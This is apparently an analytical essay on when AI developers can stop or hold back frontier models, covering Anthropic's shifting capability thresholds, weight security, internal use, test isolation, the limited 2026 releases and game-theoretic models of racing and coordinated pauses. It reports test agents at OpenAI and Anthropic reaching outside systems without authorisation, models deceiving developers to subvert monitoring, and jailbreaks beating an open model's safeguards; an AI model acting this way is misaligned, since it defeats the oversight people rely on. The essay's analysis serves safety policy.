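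The participants' records support two explanations for the weak effect. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the participants may also have used the models badly, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. The weak effect would stop being reassuring once the models improved, if the first explanation is right, or once people learned to use them better, if the second is. Hong and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, though they found that participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

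The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials secretly and never had to join the steps into one project. In other ways it probably understated the danger, since an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and use newer models with specialised tools. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

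No trial of this size can measure rare successes either. If 1 novice in 100 could complete the work with AI, a group of 77 would contain no successes almost half the time, but that success rate would be alarming if several hundred people tried. The number who would try depends on motives that trial volunteers do not share. As Karnofsky points out, the risk also depends on defences outside the model, such as controls on companies that make DNA to order.

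The trial is also too slow to act as a trigger, since it ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026. It is best used to show how far cheap tests can mislead. Its results suggest that strong scores on biology questions overstated how much mid-2025 models helped novices.

In practice, several companies act when they can no longer rule the danger out. Bengio and colleagues reported that these companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 for this reason, as Anthropic did when it activated its ASL-3 protections. This approach is sensible when the evidence is poor, because uncertainty then leads to more protection. But it also gives a company a reason to redefine a threshold when its tests can no longer show that a model is below it.

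Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons may be an example. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" the people who might make them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Since May 2026 it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The company said it changed the threshold because the new wording better described the threat. That could be right, but the models might also have crossed the old threshold.

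### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

The trigger for automated AI research has been the hardest to measure, mainly because it is hard to recognise when the pace of AI progress has doubled. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one year.

Its example starts with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which gives a 9-fold (3 × 3) "effective scaleup". A second year like this would multiply the total by 9 again, so a developer progressing at double the rate would achieve an 81-fold scaleup in a single year, rather than 18-fold.

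The standard is even harder to meet if AI speeds up research but not the supply of chips. If computing power still grows 3-fold, methods have to become 27 times as efficient for the total to reach 81. That is three years of ordinary progress in methods (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not achieve this, and Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

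Anthropic has changed this threshold repeatedly. In 2025 it also had a lower threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy and removed the lower threshold.

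The February rewrite referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic specified that it meant AI progress, and called the change a clarification. It also replaced the 2018–2024 pace with the rate of progress it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. That expected rate is closer to what the threshold is meant to capture, but nobody can observe it.

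In July Anthropic added a second comparison. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress the company observed before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models. Suppose effective scaleup was once 9-fold a year and would have slowed to 3-fold without AI, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. This is twice the rate expected without AI, because a 9-fold increase is two successive 3-fold increases, so it could have met the April test. It fails the July test because progress is no faster than before.

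Anthropic justifies the July change by arguing that a steady trend gives little reason to expect a runaway one. It wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, and says this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The argument is reasonable as long as whatever is slowing progress keeps slowing it. For example, if a shortage of chips were hiding a large contribution from AI, progress could speed up sharply when the shortage ended, and the July test would have given no warning.

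The evidence has caused as many problems as the definition. In February Anthropic argued that the risk was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, because it had too few respondents, coarse questions and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

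Another method is to look for a change in the trend of a combined test score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes how Anthropic merges results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks into one index, then fits two straight lines to the index over time and compares their slopes. A steeper second line shows that progress has sped up, but not why.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview depended on what had caused the model's gains. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the model's safety evaluations, Anthropic found that the gains were above the earlier trend but attributed them to advances by human researchers. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any previous model. In June, Anthropic placed the next major model, Mythos 5, on the expected trendline.

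Measures of daily work point more strongly towards acceleration, but they are easy to misread. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its software. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

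Experts disagree about what such figures imply. At a July 2025 workshop described in *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues), some took the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. More data on how much code AI writes would not settle this, because they disagree about whether the remaining human work will hold progress back.

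By August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests had saturated, meaning scores were too high to show further improvement. The company therefore became less confident that it was below the threshold, Webull reported. In September Anthropic again judged the risk low, for Claude Fable 5.1, and said the model's effect on research was in line with current trends.

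In November the company disclosed that it had met the threshold, a day after publishing its more reassuring assessment of Mythos 5.2. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, covered that assessment under a heading accusing the company of gaslighting its readers. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR thought plausible, the trigger came about four months late, and the models could have been speeding up work on their successors in the meantime.

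### Triggers that need little testing

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a trigger that is easier to observe. Computing power is the simplest, because the developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins and an outsider could check the records. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, because better methods can make a model more capable without using more of it. It is therefore more suitable for deciding when to test, as in Anthropic's old fourfold rule, than for deciding when to stop.

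A tripwire can also depend on how a company uses a model. Like Anthropic's reporting duty for internal models, a stop-condition could apply once a company uses a model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whatever the model's test scores. The company would know from its records when this use began. But it would still need to define "large-scale", and it could avoid the rule by keeping a person nominally in charge.

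Detecting an incident requires even less inference. In a proposed legal framework, Anthropic lists events that would count as safety incidents, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An injury is usually easier to establish than a doubling in the rate of progress, though deception may go unnoticed and people could disagree about what counts as "materially" greater. A rule that stopped work after such incidents could catch dangers the tests had missed, as incidents during testing have already done, but only after the model had acted.

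## Observation: what happens to models that are held back

A developer that cancels a release still has the model's weights on its servers. Its staff can usually keep using the model, and its testers may be running it with the safeguards off. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI kept strong models from the general public for a time, which provides some evidence of how well containment works and how much time it gains.

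### Protecting the weights

Theft of the weights would undo a stop immediately. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five security levels for judging how well weights are protected. Each level is defined by the strongest attackers a developer could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
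| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies when the theft is a top priority |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 is largely how badly a state wants the model. Stopping its release could make a state want it more, because stealing the weights may be the only way to get a model that nobody can buy or download. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes attackers at the top level as having expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art".

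Anthropic recommends security at roughly SL4 for models that can replace scarce weapons experts and for models that automate research. It said in November that it had met the automated-research threshold. The recommendation doesn't bind Anthropic because it is addressed to the industry as a whole, and Anthropic's own plan for automated research doesn't specify a security level.

Securing a held-back model's weights does not protect the methods used to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that these methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can give some of them away. A rival that learned them could train its own version of the model if it had the computing power.

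### Limiting use inside the company

Employees can misuse a model too. The insider controls that Anthropic recommends for automated research would have to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and for staff who alter a model without permission. One precaution is to divide access so that nobody can both change a model and run it unobserved.

A model that is never released could still eventually affect the public if it is used to help build its successor, because it may pass on its faults as well as its abilities. Anthropic's policy includes the possibility that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could manipulate the training of later systems.

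A rule that covers only public release does not stop a developer from using a held-back model to build the next one. Suppose a developer finishes model A in January and postpones its release until July. Meanwhile, its researchers use A to build model B, which takes them eight months instead of the twelve it would have taken without A. B is ready in September whether the developer releases A in January or July. The delay therefore gives outsiders more time to prepare for A but not for B, and when B is ready they have had two months' experience with A instead of eight. To delay B, the rule would have to restrict internal use, as a waiting period does.

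The effect may already be large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. This is a chief executive's judgement, and the measurements that might confirm it are hard to interpret.

A ban on all internal use would be too broad, since a developer has to run a model to test its safeguards. The rule would need to allow safety work and forbid work on more capable models, but the two will often be hard to tell apart. Better training software, for example, can help with both.

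### Isolating the tests

A model has to be contained before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Testers remove its refusals and give it hazardous tasks, so the test itself can do damage if the model can reach the outside world.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that in 2026 agents they were testing reached outside systems without authorisation. The model mainly responsible at OpenAI was an internal research prototype "not intended for release", according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A rule about release would never have applied to it. Staged release therefore needs a stage before the first hazardous test, at which someone with the authority to call off the test checks that the test environment is isolated.

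Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the OpenAI case from outside. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They focused on one week in July and did not assess earlier training incidents or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their report is good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but it cannot show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

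METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log them systematically. Without such logs, nobody can work out an incident rate. Forty incidents in ten thousand test runs would be alarming, while forty in ten million might not be. The counts are also a poor way to compare companies, because one that looks hard for incidents will find more of them. The disclosed cases show that isolation has failed at two leading developers, but not how often it fails or which developer is best at preventing failures.

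### The limited releases of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of a developer holding back a finished model because of what it could do. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026, according to the Amazon Web Services page *Claude Mythos Preview*. Access was through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders a head start in finding flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners that were to use the model for defensive security work, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic.

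Anthropic chose to impose this restriction. None of the four capability thresholds in its current policy specifically concerns cyberattacks.

In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that general release would require highly robust safeguards against misuse of the model's cyber abilities, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It did not say how anyone would judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

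That announcement came out on 2 June, and Claude Fable 5 was available to the public about a week later, judging by the dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). By then the public had waited about nine weeks. Fable models offer Mythos-level abilities with safeguards that block or limit risky work, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The safeguards may have been closer to completion than the announcement suggested, or Anthropic may have accepted cruder ones that also block some legitimate security work.

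Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but without those safeguards, is still restricted to vetted security teams and life scientists. By default, Anthropic retains their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Offering one model as two products ended the wait for most users, while the model's most dangerous abilities have been available only to vetted users for eight months so far. OpenAI similarly offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security version of a model already on general release, only to defenders of critical infrastructure, Neowin reported.

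GPT-5.6 had a much shorter limited release, which began on 26 June at the US government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the recipients as "a small group of trusted partners", and Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026) put the number at roughly 20 organisations. OpenAI said Sol, the strongest version, had not crossed its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The preview was meant partly to show whether the safeguards could stop misuse without hindering legitimate work.

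OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after a 13-day preview and, according to Enterprise DNA, government clearance. It had said from the start that it planned a wide release within weeks, so the preview was more a scheduled stage than a stop. Thirteen days of use by about 20 organisations is also a limited trial for safeguards that millions of people will test.

OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access process the norm, partly because it keeps the best tools from people defending computer systems. Anthropic's own numbers somewhat support this objection. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but by June it had chosen about 200 organisations, at most about one in a thousand of those in need.

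Anthropic reported that its first partners had used their early access to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, but said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Attackers could still find any unpatched flaws once similar models spread. Nobody can observe how many attacks an immediate general release would have caused, so these cases cannot show how much harm the restrictions prevented. They do show that a company in a competitive market will sometimes delay a valuable product by several weeks even when its own policy does not require it, though a stop might have to last much longer.

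### How soon open-weight models catch up

A company can hold back only its own model. Once another developer publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, anyone with enough computing power can use those capabilities without being vetted or monitored.

For Mythos Preview, this took about five months by Anthropic's account. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, could also build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that its caution was justified. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

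A closed rival model took even less time. On 26 June, 80 days after Mythos Preview launched, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on a test of building exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws.

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models usually lag behind the frontier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry used a combined score from the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI and Raschka also compared general ability.

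| Comparison | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks on whole networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, combined cyber score | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. It considers its network attacks weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer network attacks. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, which probably makes them look slightly further behind than they are.

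Most of these figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August, the measured lag is four months. If the developer had instead withheld the model from January on, it would have gained seven months. The gain could be larger if open-weight developers learn by studying released models, but none of these comparisons tests that.

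Applying a past lag to a new model is also risky. *How far behind are open models?* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview on one measure 4.3 months later. But o1-preview dates from 2024, and nobody can know the lag for today's best model until another model matches it. AISI likewise cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

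According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks, so a full match after five months would have been unusually fast. Barry's figure suggests that the match was only partial. GLM-5.3 had been released by 17 September, when a US government testing centre published an assessment of it. If Barry counted back from that release, GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models of mid-March or earlier, before Mythos Preview appeared. It may have had Mythos Preview's most worrying ability but been less skilled at using it.

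For cyber abilities, a developer acting alone might therefore gain about four to seven months by holding a model back, or longer after an unusual jump. That is enough time to patch many software flaws, if someone finds them and users install the fixes. The same delay may help much less with a model whose danger is biological, because vaccines and other defences against a new pathogen usually take longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

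## Formal models: when competitors can keep a promise to stop

A developer that stops alone gains only as much time as its rivals need to catch up, so its decision whether to stop depends heavily on what it expects them to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a promise to stop is worth keeping. Its conclusions follow from assumptions about what each developer wants and can observe, and much of the disagreement about AI races is over those assumptions.

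### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

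Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. It loses ε/*n*, because it makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the two amounts are equal and

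*s* = μ/(*en*),

or 1 if μ is at least *en*. More enmity lowers safety because losing hurts more. More teams lower it because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own lack of precautions.

When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety according to its lead over the runner-up. A team far ahead can be careful, while one that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. With μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

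| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

One exception is that extra teams make the race slightly safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. Another exception is that making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private when enmity and μ are both low.

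The result on information, which seems to count against transparency, comes from a race in which each team chooses only once. In that race, a team that learns a rival is close can cut corners, but it cannot make an agreement or respond to a broken one. Developers who deal with each other for years can do both, and the most useful information for them is whether a rival has kept its agreements.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a race with repeated choices. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and the unsafe choice also paid more immediately. The player who was ahead at the end won a large prize but risked a setback. The main finding was that players who fell behind chose unsafe development. If developers behave similarly, a pause that leaves one of them well behind could make that developer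 more reckless afterwards.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both stopped. In an assurance game, a developer prefers to stop if its rival stops, and races only if it expects the rival to race. To keep a promise to stop, developers in an assurance game mainly need confidence that the other will stop too, while those in a prisoner's dilemma also need some penalty for cheating.

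*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms for which further development raises the developer's profits but might permanently end both firms' profits. Once its rival has stopped, a firm's decision to stop depends on how the gain from continuing compares with the risk. If another month of work would raise all the firm's future profits by 2 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, the firm carries on. If the gain is the same but the risk is 3 percent, it stops.

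Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies similar reasoning to countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan assumes that each of two countries values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. After development costs, the outcome is worth 2.5 to each country if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, it is worth 3.2 to that country and 0.6 to the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, but both would do better if both paused than if both advanced.

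If the risk of advancing alone is 35 percent instead of 20, Gan's formula values advancing alone at 2.45, slightly less than restraint. The same two countries are then in an assurance game. Nobody knows this risk to within 15 percentage points. For the risk from unrestrained development, Gan tries values as far apart as 25 and 75 percent and doesn't present either as an estimate.

A developer's incentive to stop also depends on the type of danger. An AI that escaped human control would probably harm its developer along with everyone else, which gives the developer a selfish reason to stop. Most victims of a biological attack planned with a chatbot would be outsiders, so the developer has less to lose, and the situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A large and lasting prize for coming first also pushes the situation toward a prisoner's dilemma. Decisions depend on what the people in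 charge believe about these risks and rewards, so one side may see an assurance game where the other sees a prisoner's dilemma.

Some executives talk as if they were in an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers are weak evidence, because a developer that planned to cheat would also want its rivals to believe it was willing to stop.

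### How quickly someone must discover cheating

Developers can keep holding back even in a prisoner's dilemma if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose two developers each earn 3 per period if both hold back and 1 if both race. A developer that races secretly while the other holds back earns 5. Each developer's discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of earnings a period from now. It is lower for developers that are impatient or think the game may end soon.

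Both promise to hold back, and to race forever once they discover that the other has cheated. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. If discovery takes *k* periods, a cheat earns 5 in each of those periods and 1 in each period afterwards. The two choices are worth:

- keeping the promise: 3/(1 − δ)
- cheating: [5(1 − δ^*k*) + δ^*k*]/(1 − δ)

Restraint holds when 3 is at least 5 − 4δ^*k*, which simplifies to

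δ^*k* ≥ 0.5.

The discount factor must be at least 0.5 if discovering cheating takes one period, about 0.79 if it takes three, 0.89 if it takes six and 0.94 if it takes twelve. Cheating must therefore be discovered before the value that the developer places on future earnings halves. A regulator can do little to make executives more patient, but it may be able to shorten the time to discovery.

Verification has to be faster as the race nears its end. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that some developer gains a decisive advantage and ends the game, even a perfectly patient developer has a monthly discount factor of at most 0.9, and restraint fails if cheating takes seven months to discover. If the chance is 20 percent, restraint fails at four months. A delay of that length is realistic. If METR's suspicion about Anthropic's July models was right, the company was about four months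 late in announcing that it had crossed its automated-research threshold.

Retaliation must also leave the cheater worse off than restraint would have. If a head start lets the cheater earn 2 per period after discovery instead of 1, restraint requires δ^*k* to be at least two-thirds. If the head start lets it earn 3 per period, the threat of a race does not deter cheating, however quickly others discover it.

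Under a grim trigger, a single false alarm also ends the agreement permanently. With a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each month, two honest developers would keep their agreement for about four years on average before racing. A temporary punishment would do less damage after a false alarm, but it would be a weaker deterrent.

### Hidden progress and distrust

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a more realistic version. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, up to a speed of 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed *g*. Both risk disaster whenever the leading model is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

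The outcome depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs. Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), lasting joint restraint is impossible because a firm always does better by racing. Above (1 − *g*)α, firms can keep to the speed of safety, and a permanent all-out race is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, either restraint or a permanent race can be an equilibrium. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Raising *g*, the speed of safety, to 0.9 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. Faster safety research therefore makes models safer and also makes restraint easier to sustain.

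In another version of the model, firms see each other's progress only when a model is released. For risks between the two cutoffs, restraint holds only if this delay is short enough, as in the worked example, because a firm that races in secret builds a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing later. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. This would work only if the evaluators were free to tell competitors what they find, and a developer's right to redact their reports could restore much of the delay.

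Better information can occasionally do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm also suspects that its rival might never stop. Both race until disaster if trust is low, but with moderate trust they might either stop at once or race to disaster. In that moderate case, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting until it has seen the other stop. Very fast news solves the problem. Anthropic's promises to delay, which depend on evidence about its competitors, could have the same problem if other developers made similar promises and each waited for the rest.

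Gan adds that a pause becomes harder to police as it goes on. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that broke the agreement later could catch up with the leader faster. In Gan's example, catching up would take 12 months if the country broke the agreement at the start, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a breach would discover it in time at the start of the pause but not a year later.

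In the example, a 32 percent chance of discovering cheating in time is enough to deter it, because a country that is caught loses so much. But as the time available for discovery shrinks, the cost of maintaining that chance rises, and after 18.9 months it exceeds what the countries gain from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. A long pause therefore needs steadily better monitoring or a limit on the growth of computing power.

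### What assumed payoffs cannot show

Nobody has measured what a company or country would gain by winning the AI race. Gan acknowledges that he had no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. Several of his other figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 18.9-month figure therefore depends on these inputs and is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last.

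Technical assumptions can matter just as much, and mathematics cannot settle which ones are right. In Gan's model, a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 7 percent risk of catastrophe if the first country to finish makes the world safe for both. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the risk is 79 percent.

Models with two stable outcomes also do not determine which one will occur. Habit, leadership or a well-timed public statement may decide whether two firms race or hold back. The models also treat each developer as a single decision-maker, although its staff, investors and board may want different things. They are most useful for checking arguments. For example, they show that developers may all continue even if everyone would be better off stopping, and that some may keep a promise to stop even if each would gain by cheating.

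### Pausing alone

The most common objection to one developer pausing alone is that it puts the least careful developer in the lead. Suppose a careful developer would have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it finished first, and a careless one would have a 40 percent chance. If each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 25 percent, but it rises to 40 percent if the careful developer drops out.

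This is a good argument against leaving the race but a weaker one against a pause shorter than the developer's lead. The leader can also pause for longer than its lead without being overtaken, because a follower learns partly from the leader's advances and has less to learn as it gets closer. Gan assumes that a country six months ahead could halt for 12 months before its rival overtook it, which implies that about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader. In this example, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, and a joint pause cuts it to 27 percent. Both results assume that the first country to finish makes the world safe.

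Companies have less room to slow down than this. GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on one important test after 80 days. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three equally careful companies that race because arriving first makes them more likely to win a commercial prize. In the model, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common limit that maximised their joint value would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent.

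If only one of the three companies slowed to that pace and the others did not react, the risk would be about 61 percent under Gan's formula. He finds that the others would slow down somewhat, so the benefit in his model is larger, but still far smaller than that of a common rule. Because all three companies in the model are equally careful, the calculation cannot test the claim that a lone pause favours careless competitors.

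The weakness of that claim is that every developer can believe it is the careful one. If they all do, they will all race, each because it thinks the others are less careful.

A developer that pauses alone may also lead a rival to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows to the pace at which safety advances and lets its rival catch up. If the rival is willing to slow down too, both then stay at a safe speed indefinitely. If the rival always races, the leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. A failed attempt therefore need not be ruinous, though the loss could be much larger outside this example.

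On balance, a pause by one developer alone makes sense when it is shorter than that developer's lead over competitors and the developer has a specific use for the time, such as fixing a safeguard. It is a poor way to keep a dangerous capability out of the world for years.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that one developer's failed test should stop several developers at once. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. The other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Work resumes only after an investigation and once adequate protections are in place. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

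| Version | What enforces the pause | Strongest objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Profit or national interest may outweigh reputation | It can begin at once, without a contract or a law |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on | Penalties tied to revenue could make that too expensive |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one auditor, which tests every developer's models | Developers may not trust one body with so much power | Objective tests and the participation of their main rivals could persuade them |
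| Legal requirement | A regulator that can investigate and fine | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them | Regulators might use existing powers, and a public body would have the final say |

The stronger versions add penalties or faster discovery, and the worked example shows how either can prevent cheating. Suppose the discount factor is 0.7 and cheating takes three periods to discover. Restraint fails because 0.7^3 is only 0.34. A fine on discovery of a little over 6, or about two periods' earnings under mutual restraint, would deter cheating. If an auditor found the cheating within one period, the fine would be unnecessary. Voluntary pausing adds neither, so it works only if public disapproval is damaging enough or the developers are already in an assurance game.

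Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor is the best compromise between what would help and what developers might accept, and they eventually want a legal requirement. A mutual auditor might ease the competition-law problem, because rivals would not have to discuss their pauses with each other. It would also make manipulation harder. If each developer had its own auditor, a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

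Alaga and Schuett do not define the most important terms of their proposal, namely which results count as failing and how similar two models must be for a failure in one to stop the other. A company with billions of dollars at stake would have a strong incentive to argue that its model was different.

Their answer to the worry about China is also weaker now. In 2023 they expected pauses to be too short for Chinese companies to catch up meaningfully, partly because export controls restricted access to chips. By 2026, leading open-weight models, including Chinese ones, were only about four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. A pause of a few weeks is still fairly safe, but a year-long pause would require Chinese developers to take part.

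### A single national project

Merging companies is another way to end a race between them. Armstrong and colleagues considered mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how a single US government project could be designed so that it is able to stop, but takes no position on whether to create one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks.

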